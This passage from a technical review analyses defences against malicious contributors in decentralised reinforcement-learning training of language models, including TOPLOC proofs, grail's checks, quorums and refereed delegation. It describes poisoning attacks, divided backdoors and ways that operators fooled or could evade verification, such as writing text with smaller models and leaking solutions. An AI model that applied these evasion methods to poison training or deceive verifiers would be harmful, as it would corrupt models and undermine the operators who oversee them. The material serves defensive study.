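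The policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units and had about 5,000 parameters on LunarLander. V-BSA also depends on discrete actions. On LunarLander with continuous controls, the test for undecided states was no longer selective, and with a fixed attack strength the attacked policy did better in two out of three runs.

### Watching workers over several rounds

A worker that always pushes in the same direction may be detectable over time, even if each update looks normal. Zheng and Chen tried two defences based on this idea on LunarLander with the FedPG-BR ensemble. They decided in advance that a successful defence must keep both the median and the largest loss below 49.7 points and retain at least 90% of the normal return when there is no attack.

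One defence compares the direction of each update with the median update of the round. It gave malicious workers an average suspicion score of 0.586 and honest workers 0.215, but the scores overlapped so much that it rejected only about a third of malicious updates. The losses in the three runs were 49, 154 and 90.

The other defence accumulates evidence against each worker over many rounds. It detected 97.5–98.5% of the malicious workers' contributions, but it also rejected 22.7–31.8% of the honest ones. The median loss fell only to 38 points and the largest only to 82, so the defence failed its test. Without an attack, it kept only 88.6% of the normal return, which would be a loss of about 26 points on a typical score of 229. Much of the 38-point median loss may therefore come from the defence itself.

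### False rewards and divided backdoors

A worker can also produce a harmful update by training correctly on false information. In *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023), one worker altered the rewards it received, within a fixed budget, in the direction that most reduced its training objective. It then ran the normal algorithm on the altered rewards. With a small budget, this worker could harm systems of three or four workers in total. With a budget a hundred times larger, it could harm a system of 100.

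These experiments used plain averaging, so they do not show how well a robust rule would resist the attack. The attack is also simple to remedy when the trainer can recompute the reward.

For tasks where it can't, Ma and colleagues propose that the server test every submitted policy and weight it by its average reward. With two workers, this recovered part of the lost performance but remained weak on harder tasks such as HalfCheetah. The weighting also has a problem when rewards can be negative. If two policies score 200 and −100, dividing each score by their sum gives weights of 2 and −1.

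Several attackers can also divide a backdoor between them. In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024) give each malicious worker a policy that responds to one part of the trigger. Each policy then looks closer to normal than one with the whole backdoor, and honest workers assemble the full response when they average the policies. On two Atari games, the divided backdoor worked about as well as an undivided one. Gao and colleagues did not test the attack against any robust aggregation rule, and their proof bounds the difference from the intended backdoor only by a constant, which need not be small.

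### What a fair test of a defence includes

The attacker in a test should know the aggregation rule and its thresholds, and should be able to adapt after the defender has set them. FedPG-BR looked secure until someone designed an attack against it. The defence that accumulates evidence has so far been tested only against an attack that doesn't take it into account. An attacker who knew about it might behave honestly in some rounds or return under a new account.

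A test should also report the score without an attack and the score of the plain mean under the same attack. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the defence does more harm than good. The assumed number of attackers should match the guarantee being tested, unless the test is meant to study what happens when that number is wrong.

More runs would also help. If losses vary as much as the three measured for V-BSA on LunarLander, reliably detecting an average loss of 50 points would take about 55 pairs of runs. Each of Zheng and Chen's runs took 1.5 to 3.5 hours, so this is feasible for small control tasks, but not for a 32-billion-parameter model.

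The false-rejection rate matters most when attackers are rare. Suppose a filter catches 98% of malicious updates and wrongly rejects 27% of honest ones. If a third of all updates are malicious, as in the V-BSA tests, about 35% of the rejected updates are honest. If only 1% are malicious, that share rises to about 96%.

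## Checking rollouts on arrival in INTELLECT-2, grail and other open runs

An organiser can inspect each rollout before training on it, without comparing contributors. INTELLECT-2 and grail both depend on such inspections.

INTELLECT-2 was the larger run. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* announced the finished model on 11 May 2025. The team started from an existing reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and trained it for about two weeks on 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 programming problems. Anyone could contribute, but probably few people did. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name or handle, at least one of whom was also an author. Collecting a batch of accepted rollouts took 22 minutes in the run with shorter answers and 29 minutes in the run with longer ones.

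Prime Intellect ran everything except the workers' machines and a blockchain ledger that recorded who had joined and what they had contributed. That included the training cluster, the validators, the relay servers that distributed the weights, a discovery service that stored workers' network addresses, and an orchestrator that invited workers and gave them tasks. All the checks therefore assume that the validators are honest. The team considered letting workers pass weights to one another, but decided against it because this would have revealed the workers' network addresses and exposed them to attack.

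### Proving which model processed the text

Workers can save money by using a smaller model or by rounding the required model's weights to fewer digits. INTELLECT-2's main defence against this is TOPLOC, which several members of its team developed.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and computes the next token's probabilities from the final layer's version of that list. The worker records these final hidden states while it generates an answer, condenses them into a short proof for every 32 tokens, and uploads the proofs with the answer. The validator runs the required model over the finished answer and compares its own hidden states with the proofs. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating because the validator already has all the tokens and can process them together, while the worker has to generate them one at a time, since each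 depends on the ones before it. Building the proofs slows a worker down by about 1%.

The comparison has to allow for small differences because two honest machines rarely get exactly the same hidden states. Graphics cards add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. An ordinary hash would reject honest work because it changes completely if a single digit changes. TOPLOC instead uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar results for similar inputs.

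Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, tested the method on changed models, prompts and numerical precision, and found no false positives or false negatives. The proof takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter model. A 5,000-token answer therefore comes with about 40 kilobytes of proof, twice the size of the answer.

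An honest worker could fail this check if its copy of the weights was corrupted. To prevent that, each worker computes a checksum of its downloaded weights and compares it with the trainer's. If the two differ, the worker discards its copy and waits for the next version.

TOPLOC shows that the required model has processed the text, not necessarily written it. A worker can have a small model write the answer and then run the required model over it once to build a valid proof. That single pass takes as little compute as the validator's check because it is the same operation.

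### Detecting text that the model did not write

INTELLECT-2 has a separate test for this cheat. The validator checks the probability that the required model gave to each token in the answer. Suppose the required model gives a token a probability of 0.001. An honest worker writes that token one time in a thousand, but a worker using a smaller model that gives it a probability of 0.1 writes it a hundred times as often. Over a whole answer, honest sampling produces mostly probabilities near 1, while text from a smaller model also produces a second cluster near 0, which the validator looks for.

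Another check stops workers from cutting answers short, for example by adding an end token in the middle of a calculation. An answer must either reach the maximum length or finish with the model's end token, and the model must have given that token a probability above 0.1. The rule also rejects some honest answers. If the model gives the end token a probability of 0.05 at some point, an honest worker will end there one time in twenty, and the answer will be rejected. Jaghouar and colleagues do not report how often this happened. It may be rare, since a trained model usually gives the end token a fairly high probability when an answer is complete.

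Neither test prevents a worker from generating many answers and uploading only the one it prefers, because every token in that answer did come from the required model.

### Prompts, rewards and files

INTELLECT-2 uses a seed to choose each worker's prompts, so a validator can repeat the choice and detect a worker that answered different ones. But the seed is predictable, so an operator with several addresses could work out in advance which address would get the most convenient prompts.

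Rewards had much weaker protection, because validators checked only that the values workers reported fell within set bounds. Those bounds had to be wide because an honest reward could be anywhere from 1 down to about −9. The reward was 1 or 0 for correctness, minus 0.0003 for every token by which the answer missed a requested length, and answers could run to about 32,000 tokens while the requested length could be as low as 2,000. A worker who reported 1 for a wrong answer would have passed. Validators could close this gap by rerunning the marking program, which would take very little compute for maths problems.

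The remaining check makes sure that each file has the right columns and loads properly, so that a malformed upload can't crash the trainer.

### Random inspection and eviction

Each upload triggers an event on the ledger that notifies the validators. They check a random subset of the submitted data. If they reject a file, the worker that sent it loses its place in the run and incurs a financial penalty. The worker also loses access to new weights, because the relay servers accept connections only from active workers.

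Random inspection would achieve little if validators did not also evict the workers they catch cheating. Suppose 30% of files are bad and validators inspect a random tenth of all files. If they only discard the bad files they find, about 28% of the accepted files will still be bad. With eviction, a worker who always cheats gets an average of nine bad files into training before being caught. Jaghouar and colleagues do not give the share of files that INTELLECT-2's validators inspected.

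*Bittensor Subnet 47* describes another open project, in which contributors train a 4-billion-parameter model themselves and commit to 10,000 rows of evidence, of which validators audit 320. Contributors must fix their submissions before anyone knows which rows will be audited. If validators always recognise a false row, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one when 100 rows (1%) are false, but only about a 28% chance when ten are. An audit of this size is therefore likely to catch someone who skips a lot of work, but it can easily miss someone who needs only a few false rows.

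### grail's version of the checks

grail-v0 covers much the same misconduct with different tests.

| Misconduct | INTELLECT-2 | grail-v0 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong model or altered weights | TOPLOC proof | Sketches of hidden states, and matching token probabilities |
| Writing the text with a smaller model | Shape of the token-probability distribution | 10th percentile of the token probabilities, and sometimes the median |
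| Ending answers early | End token with a probability above 0.1, or maximum length | End token with a probability consistent with the model, or maximum length |
| Choosing easy prompts | Seed from address, step and number of submissions | Prompt must match the one assigned |
| Reporting false rewards | Bounds on the values | Validator recomputes the reward |
| Sending malformed data | File format and loading | Token numbers, data types and format |

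Recomputing the reward is the most important improvement, because a false reward changes the advantages of the whole group.

For the hidden-state check, the worker takes the 32 largest values at a token position, since these vary least between machines. It sorts each value into one of a few numbered buckets on a logarithmic scale, from −15 to 15. It then multiplies each bucket number b_i by a random coefficient r_i between −127 and 127 and adds the results:

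$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{32} r_i b_i$$

This sum is the four-byte sketch. The coefficients come from public randomness, so the validator can compute its own sketch. It accepts the worker's sketch if the two differ by at most 50 for early tokens. This tolerance rises to about 100 for later tokens as rounding errors build up. The validator repeats the comparison at 16 positions.

The check has at most 100 bits of security, which makes a lucky guess practically impossible. Templar Research put the figure at 148 bits by treating every possible value of s as equally likely. But s is a sum of 32 random terms and is usually fairly close to zero, so someone who always submitted zero would pass about 1.3% of positions instead of 0.16%.

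A more realistic threat is a worker who runs a slightly different model, such as the previous window's version. If one value moves into the neighbouring bucket, the sketch changes by 64 on average, and the change stays within the tolerance of 50 about 40% of the time. If one value moved at each of the 16 positions, the worker would almost certainly fail the check. But the check can't detect a difference too small to move any value into another bucket. Miahi and Belilovsky state that the proof rules out rollouts from outdated versions, yet their measurements show that about 99% of the weights do not change from one step to the next. Neither the post nor their account of the deployment directly tests how well the sketch distinguishes neighbouring versions.

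### The two cheats on grail

Operators cheated on grail by writing the text with a small model and by leaking the solution in the first few tokens. Both cheats passed the hidden-state check because the required model had processed the submitted text.

Templar Research responded with a test on token probabilities. It tried several statistics, including one designed to detect two clusters, and found most of them too noisy or too sensitive to the prompt. This is some evidence against INTELLECT-2's test, which looks for two clusters. Templar Research also found that large models often produce two clusters, while smaller ones tend to produce a single cluster near zero. Both patterns have an unusual number of very unlikely tokens. The 10th percentile, which is the probability that a tenth of the answer's tokens fall below, measures this directly.

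The validator computes the 10th percentile for the whole answer and again for its opening. If an operator replaces the first ten tokens of a 1,000-token answer with tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, the overall figure hardly moves, because they make up only 1% of the answer. The figure for the opening drops sharply, because they make up a fifth of the first 50 tokens. An operator who leaked the solution in high-probability words might still pass.

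grail treats failures of the two tests differently. Templar Research saw practically no false positives in the hidden-state check, so one failure leads to an immediate ban of about two hours, or twenty windows. The probability test sometimes flags honest answers. Each failure therefore counts only as an anomaly, and the validator bans a worker when a significant fraction of its sampled rollouts fail in the same window.

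Templar Research do not publish that fraction, but an example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the test flags 5% of honest rollouts, and the validator samples 20 rollouts from each worker in each window and bans any worker with at least six failures. It would ban an honest worker about once in 3,000 windows and would almost always ban an operator who manipulated every rollout. It would ban an operator who manipulated one rollout in ten in only about 6% of windows.

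Templar Research also names speculative decoding as an unsolved problem. A small model drafts several tokens at a time, and the large model accepts or rejects them. Done properly, this is harmless because it gives the same distribution of answers as ordinary generation. But a worker could accept the drafts too readily, and the result would be hard to tell from honestly generated text.

### The window before grail's checks finish

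grail's trainer learns from each six-minute window's rollouts while the validators are still checking them. In the published run, it made about 320 updates over 100 windows, so a bad batch could affect about three updates before the validators caught it.

The trainer reduces the risk by using rollouts only from workers that validators have already scored as reliable. This keeps out newcomers with bad data, but not an operator who behaves well until gaining that status. The trainer also receives three to four times as many rollouts as it can use, and selects among them by discarding groups with identical rewards and ranking the rest partly by reward per token. That ranking could favour leaked solutions, because they are correct and short.

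A later version described by Miahi and Belilovsky keeps rollouts from several windows in a buffer and reuses them. The buffer removes old rollouts automatically. If it does not also remove a worker's rollouts when that worker is banned, a bad rollout could keep influencing the model for several windows.

### What has become of grail

By April 2026, grail's checks and default task had changed. According to the project's code page, one-covenant's *grail*, the validator now checks at least 32 positions and draws the challenge from public randomness combined with the blockchain's latest data, so workers can't predict it. The page also lists a new default task, in which the model writes programs for graphics cards and validators run them as a test. One-covenant's guide for workers describes this task as optional, so it is unclear whether it was the default or optional in the live run.

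When Covenant AI announced on 9 April that it was leaving Bittensor, it accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending payments to its projects. Steeves denied having the power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Ten days later, MEXC's *Grayscale Files Spot TAO ETF as Bittensor Network Rebounds* (2026) reported that other participants had restored grail's part of the network from the open code. This is weak evidence, because MEXC is a cryptocurrency exchange and the article is upbeat about the network's token. Even if the software is running again, it may not be training a useful model.

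### SYNTHETIC-2 and a proof of sampling

Prime Intellect's next open run, announced in *SYNTHETIC-2* (June 2025), generated data without training a model on it. Volunteers ran DeepSeek-R1-0528, whose hundreds of billions of parameters don't fit on one graphics card. Each machine therefore held a few layers and passed its results to the next.

This arrangement makes it harder to tell which machine caused a bad answer. The system treats a correct final answer as evidence that every machine in the chain behaved honestly. If an answer fails verification, validators replay the proofs one stage at a time until they find the first faulty machine, then reject the answer and withhold that machine's reward. Relying on the final answer saves a lot of checking, but it is weak evidence of honesty, because a machine that rounds its weights too coarsely or inserts an extra sentence may still help produce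 the right result.

SYNTHETIC-2 also introduced a second version of TOPLOC that addresses the cheat grail had met. A model can draw its next token by adding a random number g_v, from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability p_v. It then writes the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_v\,\left(\log p_v+g_v\right)$$

This gives every token exactly its intended probability. If the random numbers are reproducible, a validator can recompute the totals for the whole answer at once and check whether the worker wrote the winning token each time. Text from a smaller model would often contain other tokens. Rounding differences can change the winner when two totals are nearly equal, so the test has to allow a small margin.

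This check is stronger than a test on the 10th percentile because it examines the choice of each token. It could also stop workers from generating many answers and picking one, but only if the organiser assigns the random numbers. A worker who could choose them would try several sets. The announcement does not specify who chooses them.

At least one paid service uses the original TOPLOC outside reinforcement learning. The Bittensor network engy, which sells access to open models, attaches a TOPLOC fingerprint to every response. It is adding an audit that recomputes a sample of the underlying matrix multiplications, and failing this audit would prove cheating.

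### RL Swarm, where each node decides for itself

RL Swarm is the software that runs Gensyn's peer-to-peer network, in which each node trains its own model partly on other nodes' rollouts. Gensyn's *SAPO, Efficient LM Post-Training with Collective RL* describes the training method, which can work with any policy-gradient algorithm.

The nodes have no shared validator or trainer, so each one has to filter what it receives. A proof like TOPLOC would not be much use, because the nodes train different models. There is no required model to check against, and a node that uses a small one is not breaking any rule. The recipient needs text that is worth learning from. It can recompute the reward, but that will not reveal unwanted content in a correct answer.

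Having no central trainer limits some kinds of damage, because a bad rollout directly affects only the nodes that sample it. A node that checks rollouts carefully can stay safe even when other nodes are poisoned. But poisoned nodes also generate rollouts, and other nodes may learn from those.

RL Swarm was still open to anyone in early May 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026), as was CodeZero, a version for programming tasks released in November 2025. But Gensyn's priorities seem to have shifted. Its main network launched on 22 April 2026 with a prediction market, Delphi, as the first application, according to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*. Gensyn's roadmap for the third quarter puts expanding Delphi first and lists auditable training among the products still to build.

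### What operators have published about attacks

Jaghouar and colleagues explain which cheats they expected in INTELLECT-2 and how each check responds, but they give no count of rejected files, evicted workers or attempted attacks, so readers can't tell whether anyone tried to cheat. Templar Research do describe two cheats that operators used, but not how many operators were involved, how long the cheating lasted or how many of their rollouts reached the trainer.

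Both runs produced better models. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 on a 2024 maths competition, up from 76.6 for its starting model. grail's model went from 12.7% to 47.6% on a standard set of maths problems. In Miahi and Belilovsky's later deployment, with anonymous workers and 7-billion-parameter models, scores rose by about 50 percentage points on both maths and programming. Bad rollouts did not stop these models from learning, but the scores are weak evidence against subtler damage, since a model can improve at maths while also learning unwanted behaviour.

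Neither operator reports an attempt to harm the model. Perhaps nobody tried, but most of the checks would not detect an attacker who generated answers honestly and chose which correct ones to submit based on their content.

### What fraction these checks tolerate

INTELLECT-2 and grail add every rollout that passes the checks to the batch, and the trainer takes an ordinary average rather than a robust one. INTELLECT-2's trainer also limits the length of each update and clips extreme importance ratios, but neither step depends on who sent which rollout.

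The tolerated fraction therefore has a different meaning here. For the median or Krum, it depends on how many workers are Byzantine. For checks on individual rollouts, it depends on whether the checks recognise what the bad workers are doing. Suppose validators inspect a file with probability q, recognise the misconduct in it with probability c, and evict the worker as soon as they do. A worker who cheats in every file then gets an average of

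$$\frac{1-qc}{qc}$$

bad files into training. If validators inspect a tenth of the files and always recognise the problem, this is nine files, as before. If they recognise it half the time, it is 19. The number of honest workers does not appear in the formula. Ninety dishonest workers out of a hundred would contribute about 810 bad files between them and then be gone, whereas every aggregation rule fails once more than half of the workers are Byzantine.

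If the checks can't recognise the misconduct at all, c is zero and there is no limit, so a single worker could contribute bad rollouts for the whole run even if everyone else was honest. Eviction also works only if it lasts, because an operator who can return under a new account gets another nine files each time.

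## Giving the same task to several workers and comparing answers

The organiser gives the same task to several workers and accepts a result only if enough of them agree. This can expose cheating that no check on a single rollout detects, however it was done, as long as the false result differs from the honest one.

### Quorums in volunteer computing

Scientific projects that run on volunteers' home computers have used replication since the early 2000s. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes the software behind most of them, which then served about 700,000 devices. BOINC sends each job to two unrelated computers. If their results agree, the server accepts them. Otherwise it sends out more copies until enough results match (a quorum) or it reaches a limit. Einstein@Home required three matching results in its first year and two after that, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars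 and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013). The matching results must come from computers with different owners.

Matching answers are weak evidence of honest work when the usual answer is easy to guess. If nearly every number in a search for primes is composite, a volunteer who always reports "composite" will usually match the honest result. Anderson addresses this by making the program also output values from intermediate steps. Rewards of 0 and 1 are also easy to guess, so workers given the same reinforcement learning task should have to agree on more than the reward.

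Basic replication at least doubles the work. Adaptive replication in BOINC can bring the total close to that of a single copy. The server counts how many jobs in a row each computer has had confirmed. Once the count passes a threshold, the server replicates that computer's jobs only occasionally, with a probability that approaches zero as the count grows. Anderson states that the error rate can stay low even with malicious volunteers, but a patient attacker could earn a good record and then start cheating. If the server still replicates one job in fifty, the attacker gets an average of 49 false results accepted before the first comparison. An organiser who expects such attackers should set a minimum probability of replication.

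### The chance of a Byzantine majority

Suppose that a share α of a large pool of workers is Byzantine and the server picks r of them at random, where r is odd. In the worst case, all the Byzantine workers return the same false result, which wins if they are the majority:

$$P(r)=\sum_{k=(r+1)/2}^{r}\binom rk\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{r-k}$$

For r = 3, this probability is 3α²(1 − α) + α³. If 10% of workers are Byzantine, the two terms are 0.027 and 0.001, so the false result wins 2.8% of the time.

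| Byzantine share | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.27% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

Extra copies reduce errors a lot when attackers are rare, but very little when attackers make up nearly half of the workers. If 10% of workers are Byzantine and always cheat, running three copies of each task gives a 2.8% error rate. BOINC's procedure, with a quorum of two, has the same error rate but needs an average of only 2.18 copies, because the third copy matters only when the first two disagree.

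Even a small error rate per task adds up over a batch. If each of INTELLECT-2's 256 prompts per training step were one task, a vote among three workers would still leave about seven with false results, compared with about 26 without replication.

Accidental faults rarely produce the same wrong result twice, so a quorum of two is usually enough against broken hardware.

### Influence over who gets which task

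The formula allows for attackers who agree on a false result, but it assumes that they cannot influence how tasks are assigned. An operator with many accounts could decline tasks until two of its accounts receive the same one. Assigning each task to accounts with different owners' names does not prevent this if one person can register under several names.

Attackers who can recognise each other can also avoid losing any vote by cheating only on tasks where they hold a majority. The honest worker they outvote then looks like the cheat, so an organiser who bans whoever loses a vote would be removing honest workers.

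An organiser can limit this by assigning tasks with unpredictable randomness, penalising refusals, and keeping every result secret until all copies have arrived. Secrecy also stops a lazy worker from copying someone else's answer.

### Replicating gradients

Replication is simplest for gradients, because honest workers with the same data and weights should return the same vector. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved that recovering the exact sum of the honest gradients despite any s Byzantine workers requires at least 2s + 1 workers to compute each gradient. One method divides the workers into groups of 2s + 1, gives every member of a group the same data, and takes each group's majority result. No group can have a Byzantine majority, so the final model is identical to one trained without attackers, whereas robust aggregation always leaves some error.

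The number of times each gradient must be computed depends on the number of Byzantine workers, not their share of all workers. Tolerating ten of them requires 21 copies of every gradient, whether the run has 50 workers or 5,000. In one test with 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, the time spent computing gradients for an image classifier rose from 1.6 to 20.8 seconds per step. A whole step with this redundancy took about 68 seconds, compared with 30 for unprotected averaging and 254 for the geometric median. Calculating the median on the central server took most of those 254 seconds.

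*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) needs less replication because it removes most of the corruption instead of all of it. The server divides the workers into random groups of r, takes a majority vote in each, and combines the winning gradients with a robust aggregation rule. If q workers are Byzantine, setting r to about 3 + 2 log₂ q keeps the number of corrupted votes roughly constant as q grows. For q = 100, that means 17 copies of each task, compared with 201 for exact recovery. The proof requires that at most 1 in 80 workers be Byzantine.

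The experiments went well beyond that limit, with five Byzantine workers out of 45 and only three copies of each task. On average, 0.43 of the 15 votes would be corrupted, so the Byzantine share falls from 11% of workers to about 3% of votes. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, adding voting before the median raised accuracy on small colour images from 43.7% to 86.2%.

These figures depend on random placement. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) considers 15 workers in five groups of three. Two Byzantine workers placed at random corrupt 2.9% of the gradients on average, but 20% if they can get into the same group. ByzShield limits this by splitting the batch into 25 smaller tasks and giving each worker five, so that no two workers share more than one task. The table shows the share of gradients that attackers can corrupt when they choose the best positions.

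| Byzantine workers out of 15 | No replication | Groups of three | ByzShield, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% |

With six attackers, even the better arrangement is worse than no replication, and it uses three times the computation. A later assignment scheme, Aspis, lowers the share of corrupted results by up to 99% compared with either assigning tasks to groups or not replicating them, according to *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022).

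All these methods require the server to send the same data to several workers, so they do not suit workers who want to keep their data private. In a run like INTELLECT-2, a trusted trainer computes the gradients anyway, so the task to replicate is generating rollouts.

### Why honest rollouts differ

Two honest workers who answer the same prompt will normally write different texts, because the policy samples each token at random. GRPO depends on this variety among answers. In the horizontal runs that Blagoev and colleagues describe, several workers answer each prompt, but their answers are meant to differ, so the answers cannot serve as a quorum.

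Giving both workers the same random numbers removes only part of the difference between their answers, because rounding still depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics card's order of addition depends on its design, its software and how many requests it is processing at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always took its most probable token.

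Such differences rarely change the next token, but *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the texts diverge after the first token that differs. If two honest workers chose the same token 99.99% of the time, they would write identical 5,000-token answers only about 61% of the time, and a strict quorum would reject much honest work.

### Making generation reproducible

One remedy is to make honest workers produce identical text. The organiser assigns a seed for the random numbers, and all workers use the same version of the weights and do their arithmetic in the same order.

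Comparing answers is easier when workers use identical hardware. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary software gave bit-identical results when the graphics card model, software, number format and batch size were fixed. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference, so a worker needs to record only how many there were. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the results of four types of graphics card on an ordinary processor, which could let a validator check work from a card it does not own. Cankaya tested the program on a 4-billion-parameter model.

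*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed the dependence on batch size as well, by fixing the few settings that the software would otherwise choose based on its current load. All 512 seeded rollouts replayed exactly on each of three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, at 84–92% of normal throughput. Rollouts match only within one deployment, so a volunteer with a different GPU could not take part in the same vote.

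*EigenAI* (2026) reports a similar limit. Outputs matched in all 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU, but a different type gave slightly different values, so the system needs a separate pool of verifiers for each type. BOINC has long had a similar option to send copies of a job only to computers of the same class.

Separate pools weaken the quorum because an attacker can concentrate its workers in a small pool. Suppose 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine, and all ten use a rare card that only two honest workers have. A random group of three from that pool has a Byzantine majority 95% of the time.

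RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, performs every addition in a fixed order, so answers from different cards can be compared. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that generating text with RepOps took 98% longer on an 8-billion-parameter model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the extra time ranged from 58% on a data-centre card to 218% on a much smaller one. That version needed 32-bit numbers and a single card. At 32 bits, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model would take up 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of the largest card in the tests.

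Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because integer additions give the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results across two families of processor, and between a processor and a graphics card. But converting a model to integers changes its outputs slightly, so the workers would not be running exactly the policy being trained.

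If exact replay works, a worker has almost no control over what it submits. A worker could still choose which answers to withhold, unless the organiser reissues missing tasks with the same seeds.

### Comparing scores instead of text

Karvonen and colleagues accept that honest machines differ and measure by how much. Their method, Token-DiFR, relies on the same sampling procedure as the second version of TOPLOC, with reproducible random numbers added to the tokens' scores. The validator recomputes the totals and measures how far the worker's token fell short of the winner at each position:

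$$\delta=\left(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t}\right)-\left(\ell_{t}+T g_{t}\right)$$

where t is the token the worker wrote, t̂ is the token the validator would have written, ℓ is a token's score before the noise, g is its random number and T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero.

Suppose the validator's totals for "so" and "thus" are 2.308 and 2.311, but rounding on the worker's machine reversed their order, so the worker wrote "so". Then δ is 0.003, which is harmless. If the worker had instead written a token with a total of 0.8, δ would be about 1.5, which rounding probably wouldn't explain.

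In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The validator averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with values from honest machines. This comparison detected models compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler compression of the model's working memory took roughly 1,000–5,000 tokens. On one model, when the honest values came from several types of GPU, the average could not reliably detect a small increase in sampling temperature.

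Token-DiFR also detects a worker that runs a compressed model and adjusts the temperature until its tokens are, on average, as probable as honest ones. A test of average log-probability does little better than guessing in this case.

An average is less suitable for detecting someone who inserts a short phrase. Five false tokens in a 5,000-token answer are only 0.1% of the text, so they may barely change the average even if each has a very large δ. Karvonen and colleagues found that statistics that emphasise rare large deviations are better at finding occasional sampling errors. An organiser worried about sabotage would want to use one of these statistics alongside the average.

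This method compares a worker with a validator, so it doesn't need a second worker. But the validator has to be honest and able to run the model.

### Refereed delegation

Arun and colleagues' Verde works with a much less powerful referee. Several workers do the same task, and if their results differ, the referee finds the first step at which they disagree and recomputes only that step. The referee accepts the correct result if at least one assigned worker is honest, even if all the others collude.

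If 10% of workers are Byzantine, the chance that every worker assigned to a task is Byzantine is 1% for two workers and 0.1% for three. A majority vote among three workers fails 2.8% of the time.

For a training job, the search has two phases.

1. The workers send the referee hashes, which are short fingerprints, of the model at several points in training. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge. The workers rerun that interval with more frequent fingerprints, and they repeat this until they reach a single training step. With 20 fingerprints at each level, they rerun less than 6% of the job.
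2. A training step consists of a known sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications. The workers send hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation that differs. If the workers disagree about the inputs, the referee can settle the matter from earlier hashes. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, it recomputes the operation.

Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Arun and colleagues note that the method also applies to generating text. For a rollout, the search could start at the first token where two answers differ, since all earlier tokens match.

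Verde depends on exact reproducibility. Without it, rounding could make two honest workers disagree, and the referee would blame one of them. If all the workers are dishonest, the referee accepts a false result. Arun and colleagues therefore warn against choosing workers who might collude or who share a data centre, where one fault could affect them all.

A validator that can run the whole model gains little from refereed delegation, because it can check a finished answer directly. The method is more useful when the only trusted party is a small computer or a blockchain program. The paper's implementation did not yet include a blockchain version, which is difficult to build because Ethereum's virtual machine has no built-in support for fractional numbers.

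### The cost of checking one batch

Let the compute needed to generate a batch once be 1. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of verification at 3–5 times that of generation, so checking every answer adds between 0.20 and 0.33. INTELLECT-2 reported a ratio of up to 100, which would make the added compute smaller still. The table assumes that 10% of workers are Byzantine and always cheat, and it leaves out the compute needed to replace rejected answers.

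| Method | Total computation | Accepted results that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies and a majority vote | 3 | 2.8% |
| Two copies, and a third if they disagree | 2.18 | 2.8% |
| Two copies and a referee | 2, plus disputes | 1% |
| Verification pass over every answer | 1.20–1.33 | None that the check can recognise |
| Verification pass over a random tenth | 1.02–1.03 | 9.1% before any bans |

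The methods in the first three rows also need reproducible arithmetic. At Detent's speeds, three copies would take 3.3–3.6 times the compute of one ordinary run, instead of 3 times. With RepOps' overhead on the 8-billion-parameter model, they would take about 5.9 times.

Replication also yields less training data, because three workers with the same seed produce one distinct answer instead of the three they would produce with different seeds. Generating every answer three times with the same workers would have increased INTELLECT-2's 22-minute wait for a batch to more than an hour.

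However, workers do the extra computation for replication, while the organiser usually does it for verification. An organiser with many unpaid volunteers and little hardware might reasonably prefer replication.

Spot checks take by far the least computation, and their value depends on what happens to the workers they catch. They can also be too slow, because some attacks do serious damage within a few steps, before random sampling would catch them. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) found this in *SENTINEL*, which studied training in which each machine holds a few layers of the model. They also rejected full duplication because it would use half the machines for checking.

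### When the validator cannot rerun the environment

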